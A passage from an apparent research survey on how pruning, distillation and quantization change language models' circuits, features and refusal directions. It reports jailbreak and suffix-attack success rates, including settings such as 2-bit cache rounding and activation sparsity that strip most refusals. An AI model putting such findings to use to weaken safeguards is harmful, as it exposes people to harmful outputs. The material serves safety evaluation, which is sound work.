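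Checking that the original model's components are still present is also not enough. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and examined one of its best-understood circuits. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. This one has 26 attention heads and completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom came in, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is Ann. Its "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output.

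When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the MLP units by magnitude, all 26 heads remained, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The name movers still copied names, but the wrong ones. One gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The researchers argue that the heads had relied on the missing MLP units to tell the names apart.

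General measures missed much of this damage. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, was 74.6 for this model and 140.1 for one that had lost 30% of its heads at random, although the second model still chose the right name 36% of the time. Another version lost half its heads to magnitude pruning, including every head that writes the circuit's answer. Its activations still had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original's, and a CKA of 0.92.

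The intact GPT-2 has a perplexity of 11.5, so all of these models were badly damaged. Milder compression may not reverse a circuit in this way, but the experiment shows that a pruned model could keep its refusal heads and still refuse the wrong requests.

### Matching parts by what they do

Haskins and Adams made the most detailed comparison of teachers and students. They studied three pairs:

- GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and DistilGPT-2 (6 layers, 82 million).
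- BERT (12 layers, 109 million parameters), a Google model that reads the text on both sides of a word, and its student DistilBERT (6 layers, 66 million).
- Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Minitron-4B (16 layers), which Nvidia made by deleting half of Llama's layers and then distilling.

In the main task, the model reads four short phrases that end in consecutive numbers and has to predict the next number. Haskins and Adams measured the logit difference, which is the score of the right number minus the score of the last number given. It was 6.1 in GPT-2 and 3.8 in DistilGPT-2, so GPT-2 assigned the right number about 450 (e^6.1) times the probability of the last number given, and DistilGPT-2 about 43 times.

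To find each model's circuit, they went layer by layer, replacing the activations of each head and MLP with their average on scrambled prompts. They kept a component if this reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. They then tested the connections between these components in a similar way. Each model kept about 80% of its logit difference when everything outside its circuit was disabled. Disabling the circuit itself reduced the logit difference to slightly below zero in both models.

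Next they worked out what each part does. They read the attention patterns and trained simple classifiers to detect when information about the numbers appears in the residual stream. They also put activations from intact prompts into runs on scrambled ones, to see which parts restored the right answer. This allowed them to match heads by role:

| Head's role in GPT-2 | In DistilGPT-2 | Change in GPT-2 when disabled | Change in DistilGPT-2 when disabled |
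| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the numbers in the sequence | Kept | −33% | −88% |
| Move the numbers to the last token | Kept | −42% | −73% |
| Find the next number (successor head) | Kept | −35% | −78% |
| Detect repeated items | Dropped | −28% | None to disable |

The student also merged the functions of two MLPs into one. GPT-2 computes the next number in the MLPs of layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), while DistilGPT-2 does so in its layer 4 MLP alone. DistilGPT-2 also dropped the function of another GPT-2 MLP, which helped because that MLP pushed the output toward repeating the last number.

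Haskins and Adams attribute the student's larger losses to a lack of backup heads. The percentages overstate the difference somewhat, because the student starts from a lower logit difference. In absolute terms, disabling the number-detecting head lowers the logit difference by about 2.0 in GPT-2 and 3.3 in DistilGPT-2. The losses are 2.1 and 2.9 for the successor heads, and 2.5 and 2.7 for the heads that move numbers. The student can tolerate a smaller loss before it makes errors, but its heads are not two or three times as important as GPT-2's.

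The three kept heads are numbered 4, 11 and 1 within their layers in both models. They sit in layers 4, 7 and 9 of GPT-2 and layers 2, 3 and 4 of DistilGPT-2, about where they would be if the student had started with copies of alternate layers of its teacher. The student therefore probably inherited the heads' weights rather than relearning them from its teacher's outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found the same successor pair active in a different task, choosing a year later than a given one, where the two heads' attention patterns had a correlation of 0.945. A student that started from random weights might resemble its teacher much less.

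In the BERT pair, disabling the number-detecting head lowered the logit difference by 7% in the teacher, BERT, and reduced it to zero in the student, DistilBERT. Only the last MLP showed the opposite pattern. Disabling it lowered the logit difference by 77% in BERT but only 5% in DistilBERT, even though its activations were very similar in the two models (cosine 0.93). Components with similar activations can therefore differ greatly in importance.

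The Llama pair differed least. Disabling one component lowered performance by an average of 0.8% in Llama and 2.2% in Minitron across all heads and MLPs, compared with 3.1% and 12.2% in the GPT-2 pair. The Llama pair's losses were smaller partly because its models have many more components, so each one contributes less on average. Minitron did slightly better than its teacher on the number task, but eight of its components each caused a loss of at least 20% when disabled, compared with only two of Llama's. This is the study's clearest example of two models performing similarly but computing differently. Haskins and Adams did not map full circuits for this pair.

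None of their tasks concerns safety, and none of the six models is a chat model trained to refuse. The Llama result is also weak evidence that larger students are more robust in general. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that larger models recovered a smaller share of comparable losses in retrieving information, and warns that tolerance of compression at one size is not enough to predict tolerance at another.

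### The alignment score

Mapping circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams also propose a score that a program can compute. Each component c gets an influence between 0 and 1:

I(c) = max(0, loss from disabling c) / largest loss from disabling any one component

The program then pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component c′ of the same type, head or MLP. The similarity S is based on cosines between their activations. The alignment score is the average, over all teacher components, of

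S(c, c′) · (1 − |I_T(c) − I_S(c′)|)

Suppose a teacher has two heads, P and Q. Disabling P lowers the logit difference by 2 and disabling Q lowers it by 1, so their influences are 1 and 0.5. In the student, disabling the match for either head lowers it by 1.5, so both matches have an influence of 1. If the similarities are 0.9 for P and 0.8 for Q, the score is ½ · (0.9 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5) = 0.65. If the student had kept the teacher's balance between the two heads, the score would be ½ · (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

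| Pair | Task | Alignment score | Gap in logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama / Minitron | Factual questions | 0.981 | 0.72 |
| Llama / Minitron | Numbers | 0.978 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 | Numbers | 0.945 | 2.20 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 | Number words | 0.940 | 5.53 |
| GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 | Names | 0.918 | 3.70 |
| BERT / DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.887 | 0.88 |
| BERT / DistilBERT | Names | 0.880 | 1.80 |
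| BERT / DistilBERT | Number words | 0.841 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 / DistilBERT | Numbers | 0.765 | 6.29 |

Haskins and Adams point out that on both number tasks, the BERT models are closer to each other in performance than the GPT-2 models are, but have lower alignment. They take this as evidence that similar outputs can come from different computation. This evidence is not very strong, since the BERT models perform similarly partly because both do badly.

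The score also has problems. GPT-2 and DistilBERT are not teacher and student, yet they score 0.765, so the useful part of the scale seems to begin well above zero. Components that matter in neither model still add their full similarity to the average. In Llama, fewer than 1% of components reduce performance on the number task by more than 10% when disabled, so the score of 0.978 mostly reflects components that matter little for the task. The exact values are also unstable. With 100 examples instead of 384, the GPT-2 pair's score on the number task fell from 0.945 to 0.865, and other reasonable choices of normalization and matching gave values from 0.81 to 0.95. The order of the three pairs stayed the same under all these changes.

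A student can score high even if it can't do the task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that DistilGPT-2 scores 0.918 on the sentences with two names but picks the right name only 35% of the time. They searched the student for the heads that most resembled GPT-2's name movers, a method that always returns a match, whether or not the student has the function. Some of the heads they found had attention patterns with a correlation of up to 0.78 with the teacher's, but none favored the right name. For one name mover, they chose a head in the student's layer 0, while Haskins and Adams chose a loose match in layer 5.

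The score also can't compare models of different widths as it stands, because it depends on cosines. All the pairs in the study have equal widths. Haskins and Adams suggest using the score during training to discourage shortcuts. This idea is related to circuit distillation, which trains a student to match its teacher's internal components as well as its outputs.

### Do the original's features still describe a pruned model?

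Circuits take a lot of work to find for each task. Sparse autoencoders offer a broader comparison, because they cover thousands of features at once. An autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The function σ removes weak values. A pruned model shares the original's coordinates, so researchers can train an autoencoder on the original and apply it unchanged to the pruned model. The unexplained variance is the total squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between the activations x and their reconstructions x̂, divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their average. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always using the average.

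Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did this with Gemma 3 1B and an autoencoder that Google had trained on the unpruned model:

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.011 | 64 |
| Half the weights removed with Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Half the weights removed by magnitude | 0.077 | Over 1,000,000 |

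Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing autoencoders remain usable on models pruned with Wanda. This is hard to accept for Gemma 3. Judging by its perplexity, the pruned model could no longer predict text, yet the original's features still accounted for 97.6% of the variance in its activations. One possible reason is that a few very large activation values make up most of the variance, so an autoencoder can score well by reconstructing those accurately. Explaining most of the variance doesn't guarantee that any particular feature, such as one for refusal, still works.

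The advantage of Wanda over magnitude pruning is better supported. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain it with a quantity they call perturbation energy:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW · x‖²

ΔW is the change that pruning makes to a layer's weights, and x is the layer's input, so ε² is the average squared error in the layer's output. Magnitude pruning does not use x, while Wanda's score includes the size of each input, so it tends to keep ε² lower. SparseGPT, another pruning method, also uses information about how inputs vary together. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.3 and −0.3, deleting both weights leaves the output unchanged, but Wanda's score still includes an error for each.

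Gupte and colleagues prove that the autoencoder's average squared error on the pruned model is at most

(√E₀ + (1 + L) · ε)²

E₀ is the autoencoder's error on the original model, and L is the most by which the autoencoder can magnify a change in its input. A small ε therefore guarantees that the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations well. If ε is large, the reconstruction could be much worse, but it isn't necessarily.

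They tested this on four models, most thoroughly on Gemma 2 2B with half its weights removed. In the middle third of the layers, explained variance fell from 0.876 to 0.851 with Wanda, 0.828 with SparseGPT and 0.778 with magnitude pruning. Both methods that take activations into account clearly beat magnitude pruning, but Wanda also beat SparseGPT, which in theory should have done best.

Gupte and colleagues also tested whether switching features off still changed the model's behavior as intended, for example by removing a false link between gender and profession. In the same layers, the score on this test fell from 0.305 to 0.240 with Wanda and to 0.130 with magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning thus reduced the features' explained variance by 11% but their effect in interventions by 57%. The middle layers degraded most under every method, probably because errors from earlier layers accumulate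 there. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues selected in the smaller Llama models also came from near the middle.

Researchers can also check features one at a time. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B before and after quantization and counted a feature as surviving if its strengths in the two runs had a correlation above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99% of features survived. At 7 bits, 81% survived, even though perplexity improved by 5.6%. At 6 bits, 51% survived, and the rest were degraded but not lost. At 4 bits, only 12% survived. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, with one scale for each output of a layer, so practical 4-bit methods would probably do less harm.

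Quantization and pruning mostly damaged the same features. When Duan pruned the model until its perplexity roughly matched the 6-bit version's, the correlation between the two sets of damage scores was 0.98. Features that never fire strongly were the most fragile. At 6 bits, 5% of features in the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. This suggests that a refusal feature would be relatively likely to survive if it fires strongly on harmful requests, but Duan did not look at refusal.

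Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on pruned models and looked for each original feature among the new ones. Features that fire rarely survived much better than common ones. This seems reassuring for refusal, whose features should be rare in ordinary text, but some rare features may match only because both autoencoders started from the same random values. The comparisons appear to have used the same starting values for both, and rarely active features change least during training. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different starting values had fewer than 4% of their features in common.

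### Crosscoders

Autoencoders trained on one model are of little use for a student with different coordinates. A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for several models together. It encodes the activations of all the models on the same token into a single list, then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

z = σ(Σₘ Wₘ · hₘ + b),  ĥₘ = Dₘ · z

The activation hₘ can have a different number of dimensions in each model m. Each feature's direction in model m is a column of Dₘ. If that column has a large norm in one model and a norm close to zero in another, the feature seems to belong only to the first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use the method on models with different architectures. Among the features specific to one model, they found a mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing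 to reproduce copyrighted text.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, applied crosscoders to three Qwen models before and after distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each feature, they divided the column length in the distilled model by the sum of the column lengths in both models. Lengths of 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model give a share of 0.75, and equal lengths give 0.5. Most features had a share close to 0.5. The features most specific to the distilled models included ones for checking an answer and for doubting a previous step, often marked by the word "wait". Removing reasoning features made words like "wait" less likely in the distilled models and had little effect on the base models.

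This comparison is between a student before and after distillation, so it can show what the student gained but not whether the teacher uses the same features. The count of new features may also be too high, because Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoder with a penalty on column lengths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. It can shrink a weak but real column to zero, or the crosscoder can represent the same concept with different features in each model. The removal tests provide some protection against this error.

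Minder and colleagues largely avoided the problem by keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalizing length. They used this method to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found several features specific to the chat model that respond to different reasons for refusing. The same method could show which of these features a compressed chat model keeps.

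*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the improved kind of crosscoder and includes the teacher in the comparison. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and two of its three teachers were more than twice as wide. On-policy distillation created no new features in the student. The wider teachers had 42 and 30 features that were largely exclusive to them, and the student acquired none of these. The firing rates of over 98% of the student's frequently used features changed by less than 20%. Where training changed the student most, the features that changed most included those for words such as "wait" and "so". When the teacher was the same width as the student, the firing rates of these features moved close to the teacher's.

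Such small changes can still affect performance. In another pair of models, the student did better if it first trained on the teacher's answers. Yu and colleagues took the change in feature strengths that this training produced and added it to a student that had skipped the training, without altering its weights. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had trained on the answers. Applying the same change to shuffled features didn't help.

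If refusal works the same way, on-policy distillation could change how readily a student's existing refusal features fire but could not add new ones. The student's earlier training would then determine which refusal features it has. But Yu and colleagues distilled only on mathematics, with students that could already attempt the problems, and examined only one middle layer. Teaching refusal to a student with no safety training would be a much harder test.

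## Removing single weights and lowering precision

Chhabra and Khalili compared the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after compression. They concluded that pruning displaces the refusal direction, that quantization leaves it almost unchanged, and that the displacement explains why pruned models are less safe. Their measurements support the first two claims but not the third, and there is some doubt about how far the direction really moved.

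### Where the refusal direction goes

Chhabra and Khalili removed half of each model's weights, choosing them either with Wanda or by magnitude. They ran Wanda with two kinds of calibration data. The ordinary data was Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, without its safety-related prompts. The safety data paired harmful instructions with Llama-2's refusals.

Chhabra and Khalili also tested two quantization methods. LLM.int8() uses 8 bits for most numbers and 16 for outliers. AWQ uses calibration text to find the weights that multiply large activations, and rounds those more precisely. They list a compression rate of 50% for every method, which means 8 bits per weight for a 16-bit model. Developers usually run AWQ at 4 bits, so this may be a mild test of quantization.

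The whole search for the best refusal direction was repeated in each compressed model. Token positions in the table count back from the end of the prompt, so −1 is the last token.

| Model | Compression | Best layer | Best position | Cosine with original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude | 14 → 12 | −1 → −5 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, safety data | 14 → 12 | −1 → −5 | 0.35 |
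| Llama-2 | Wanda, ordinary data | 14 → 14 | −1 → −5 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | LLM.int8() and AWQ | 14 → 14 | −1 → −1 | 0.996 for both |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, safety data | 12 → 13 | −5 → −5 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, ordinary data | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 | LLM.int8() and AWQ | 12 → 12 | −5 → −5 | 0.99 for both |

For Llama-3 with safety data, Chhabra and Khalili give the original position as −1. This is probably a slip, because they give −5 in their other Llama-3 rows, as do Arditi and colleagues. They left out Llama-3 with magnitude pruning because that model had lost too much general ability.

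A single direction still controlled refusal in all nine compressed models. Removing it made the models answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But these tests used the new direction Chhabra and Khalili found in each compressed model, not the original model's direction, so they don't establish that the old mechanism still operates. Their repair method, which strengthens the original model's direction in the pruned weights, lowers several attack success rates, so the pruned models probably still respond to that direction.

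The low cosines are hard to interpret because most of them compare refusal directions from different layers or token positions. These directions vary between layers and positions even within one unmodified model, so a cosine of 0.35 between layer 12, position −5 and layer 14, position −1 could come largely from the difference in location. The missing baseline is the cosine between the original model's own directions at those two locations. Among the pruned models, only Llama-3 with ordinary data can be compared at the same layer and position, and its cosine is 0.90.

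The change in layer could also be smaller than it looks. The search selects the best of many candidates, so a slight change in their scores can change which one it selects. Suppose that in the original model, removing the layer 14 candidate lowers the log-odds of refusal by 9.0 and removing the layer 12 candidate lowers them by 8.9. If pruning changes either number by 0.2, the best layer can switch from 14 to 12 although both candidates work about as well as before. Chhabra and Khalili report only the selected candidates, so we can't tell how close the others were.

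### Does displacement explain lost safety?

Chhabra and Khalili argue that a change in the refusal direction is associated with lower safety. They tested 100 harmful requests in several ways, including stating them plainly, changing how the model samples words, and adding adversarial suffixes. The sampling figures below are for prompts without instruction markers.

| Model | Cosine | Plain | Altered sampling | Suffix |
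| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, original | | 16% | 27% | 9% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, safety data | 0.35 | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary data | 0.54 | 17% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Llama-3, original | | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, safety data | 0.73 | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary data | 0.90 | 4% | 12% | 13% |

Two of the Llama-2 models have refusal directions at the same layer and position, with nearly the same cosine, yet one answered 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. Displacement of the refusal direction can't account for that difference, but general damage to the model might. On five ordinary benchmarks, the magnitude-pruned model averaged about 54% and the Wanda model about 60%.

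Among the Wanda models, the version with the lower cosine similarity resisted suffix attacks better in both families, the opposite of the expected relationship. Llama-3 pruned with ordinary data kept its layer, position and most of its direction, but still became clearly easier to attack.

Chhabra and Khalili measured attack success only in models whose direction had changed, so they have no attack rates for any quantized model. They claim that quantized models are safer because the direction does not change, but they rely on other studies to show that these models are safer.

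### Does pruning do more harm than quantization?

The main study of this kind is *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024). According to Chhabra and Khalili, quantized models in that study greatly outperformed pruned ones on several measures of safety and trustworthiness. *Silent Alarm* (2026), citing the same study, adds that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

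Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported that light pruning could make models safer. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, put each into ten jailbreak prompts, and used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models. Llama-2 became more resistant at 10% and 20% sparsity, with refusal rates up by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30%, it did worse than the original. Vicuna also improved up to 20%. Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, barely changed.

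Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning sharpens attention, so the model attends less to the story wrapped around a request. Their other tests add little support. With requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, the original Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 jailbreak prompts and the version with 20% sparsity refused 5,706. An automated suffix attack on ten requests succeeded four times against the original and never against the version with 30% sparsity, a difference they report as significant (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09. At 40% sparsity, the attack again succeeded four times.

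These results are compatible with Hong's because the amounts of pruning were so different. Attention accounts for about a third of the weights in a Llama-2-7B layer, so 20% sparsity in attention removes only about 7% of the layer's weights, whereas Chhabra and Khalili removed 50%.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tests newer models than these. It compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with several methods and scored each result against the original model, where 100 means no loss. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. SmoothQuant moves some outliers from activations to weights, then rounds both.

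| Method | Llama-3.1-8B safety | Qwen-2.5-7B safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanda, half the weights | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 101.9 | 96.3 |

In Qwen, pruning did more harm than any quantization method, as Hong's results would suggest. In Llama, pruning did no measurable harm and GPTQ did the most. Whether pruning or quantization does more harm therefore depends on the model and the quantization method.

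The Llama safety scores should be read with some caution. After pruning with Wanda, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77% to 19%, and a model that weak may write harmful answers so poorly that they are scored as safe. The safety score also averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. For example, a model that keeps 80% of its jailbreak resistance, 100% of its misuse refusals and 120% of its score on harmless requests averages 100%. Across all 17 compressed models in the study, including distilled ones, retained safety had almost no rank correlation with retained general performance (−0.04).

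### When a stable refusal rate hides changed answers

Even a plain refusal rate can hide changes that cancel out. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave the same 100 harmful prompts to six chat models and to versions with 8-bit weights, 4-bit weights, or 10% or 20% of their weights removed by magnitude. They report how many prompts changed outcome and how many refusals disappeared. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of new refusals:

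| Model and compression | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 4-bit | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 20% pruned | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 4-bit | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 20% pruned | 7 | 2 | −5 |

Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades safety, but total refusals rose in 12 of their 24 compressed models, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 6. The refusals lost to compression still matter, because an attacker needs only the prompts that work. However, random disturbance near the boundary between answering and refusing would produce much the same pattern.

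Some of the changes may only be in wording, because the study counts a response as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contain any of several terms, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". These terms can also appear in an answer that gives a warning and then complies.

Results from other models are similarly mixed. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), one model complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests at full precision, 19.0% after 4-bit rounding and 11.0% after AWQ. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal of harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. Refusal rates varied much more between the uncompressed models, from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of model can matter more than the compression method.

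### Why studies disagree

The amount of damage is one reason for the disagreement, because attack success doesn't rise steadily with damage. The clearest example comes from a method that sets small activations to zero and leaves all the weights at full precision. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and tested 520 harmful requests:

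| Activations set to zero | Attack success | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 8.05 |
| 25% | 28.9% | 8.09 |
| 50% | 57.1% | 8.57 |
| 90% | 0.02% | 206 |

The model first lost its refusals while it could still write well. By 90% sparsity it could no longer write well enough to give harmful answers. A study that tests only light or only heavy pruning could therefore find little effect on attack success and miss the peak in between. Refusal can also deteriorate abruptly, as it did in a vision-language model between 30% and 50% sparsity with Wanda in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Quantizing the model to 4 bits preserved refusal better.

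The choice of judge can reverse a result when a model produces gibberish. Phrase-matching counts gibberish as a successful attack. Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to recognize incomplete or irrelevant answers, but counted those as successful jailbreaks too. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues used counts only harmful answers, so it treats gibberish as safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that phrase-matching and a language-model judge differed by 65 percentage points on the refusal rate of one 4-bit Mistral model. Two language-model judges agreed much better with each other, on 89.9% of responses.

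### Calibration data

Studies also differ in their calibration data, which matters a good deal for pruning. For example, a weight of 0.2 might multiply an input that is active mainly when the model is about to refuse. If the norm of that input is 0.5 on ordinary text, the weight's Wanda score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and Wanda will probably remove it. If refusals in the calibration data raise the norm to 6, the score rises to 1.2 and Wanda will probably keep the weight.

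Chhabra and Khalili's results fit this account. With safety data instead of ordinary data, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 24% to 13% in pruned Llama-2 and from 13% to 4% in pruned Llama-3. With 100 requests, each difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The safety data and the test requests came from different parts of the same dataset, AdvBench, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request. Using safety data also lowered Llama-2's average accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks by about two points.

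The same thing happens with other skills. When von Rad and colleagues replaced web text with reasoning problems as calibration data, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of school mathematics problems instead of 36.9%. The change didn't significantly improve reasoning in quantized models. Von Rad and colleagues describe quantization as much less sensitive to calibration data, but poorly chosen data can evidently still do harm. The appendix to *UNICOMP* reports that reasoning data lowered one quantized model's score on a common-sense test from 79.6 to 54.6.

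Data has a much larger effect when a quantization method also trains the model. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested quantization-aware training with datasets that contained directly or indirectly harmful material. Attack success in the 4-bit models rose to between 67.5% and 83.7%, while general usefulness fell by less than 2%. Most of the increase probably comes from fine-tuning on harmful material, which can undo safety training at any precision.

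### Why rounding disturbs a direction less than deletion

The near-perfect cosines after quantization have a fairly simple explanation. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, and b-bit quantization covers the range from −4σ to 4σ. The step between allowed values is then

S = 8σ / 2ᵇ

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their average square is

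S² / 12 = (16/3) · σ² / 4ᵇ

Each extra bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter. Dividing by σ², the average squared weight, makes rounding comparable to pruning:

| Change to the weights | Squared error as a share of σ² |
| --- | --- |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.008% |
| 4-bit rounding | 2.1% |
| Deleting the smaller half | 7.1% |
| 3-bit rounding | 8.3% |
| 2-bit rounding | 33% |

By this estimate, 8-bit rounding disturbs the weights almost a thousand times less than deleting half of them. Rounding to 4 bits disturbs them only about three times less, and rounding to 3 bits disturbs them no less than deletion does. Real methods do better than these figures because they use many scales and take the inputs into account, but the same reasoning applies.

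The kind of error also matters. Rounding errors are positive about as often as negative and have little to do with a weight's role, so they spread over thousands of directions in the residual stream, and only a small part falls along any one. Deletion always moves a weight to zero, and Wanda uses ordinary text to choose which weights to delete. If it is more likely to delete weights whose inputs are active on harmful requests, the errors fall mainly on those requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, so an error cancels only if it is common to both groups.

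A cosine can also make a sizable change look small. If an error is perpendicular to the original direction and δ times as long, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√(1 + δ²). A cosine of 0.99 therefore means an error about 14% as long as the original direction. Llama-3 pruned with ordinary data has a cosine of 0.90, which means an error 48% as long.

### Where rounding fails

Very low precision damages refusal badly. Kadadekar tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. The largest change in any model's refusal rate was 2.7 percentage points at both about 5 bits and about 4 bits. It grew to 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits.

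Rounding can also affect the attention cache, where a model keeps information about earlier tokens for its attention heads to read. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates on 320 harmful requests:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
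| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Lowering precision to 4 bits had little effect on refusals in most models, but lowering it to 2 bits removed most of them. Llama refused more requests at 3 bits than at full precision, although it also answered 12% of the requests it had originally refused. Mistral's total number of refusals barely changed at 4 bits, but it answered 20% of the requests it had refused before. At 2 bits, some of the responses that stopped counting as refusals are probably incoherent text.

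Some models refused less often at 4 bits even though their refusal directions barely changed, which is harder to explain. Kadadekar tested 11 model versions quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, and in 7 of them refusal fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed stable or improved. The cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after quantization was above 0.97 in all 11. Neither this similarity nor the uncertainty of the first output token distinguished those 7 versions from the other 4. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was also true in the versions that kept refusing.

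This also weakens Chhabra and Khalili's explanation. In their pruned models, how far the direction moved didn't predict the loss of safety, and Kadadekar's quantized models lost safety even though the direction stayed in place.

One possible reason is that a cosine ignores length. In the earlier example, two harmful requests lay at 7 and 5.8 along the refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses anything above 5. If quantization shrinks all positions by 20%, the requests move to 5.6 and 4.6, and the model answers the second one, even though the direction is the same and the cosine is 1. Kadadekar didn't measure the length of the direction but suggests doing so as a next step. Later layers could also respond less to the same signal.

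Rounding alone may not explain the largest losses, though. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points of refusal with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while its text quality score rose by more than 8 points, which less precise weights shouldn't cause. The 4-bit GGUF versions of the same six models changed by at most 2.7 points, so something other than the number of bits must matter, such as the quantization method, its calibration data or the software that ran the models.

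### Rounding activations as well as weights

Activations are harder to round than weights because they have outliers. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at full precision and used SmoothQuant to round only the activations. Attack success rose from 0.19% to 41.9% at 8 bits and 55.2% at 4 bits. With OmniQuant, it rose to 33.5% at 8 bits and 47.1% at 4 bits.

The 8-bit result is hard to reconcile with that of von Rad and colleagues, who found no loss of safety in the same model after SmoothQuant rounded both its weights and its activations to 8 bits. Perplexity in Zhang's version rose from 8.05 to 9.56, a large increase for 8-bit rounding, which may help explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues describe using a single scale for a whole activation vector, so one outlier could make every other value less precise. If their implementation worked that way, the result is evidence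 against crude rounding of activations more than against 8-bit models in general.

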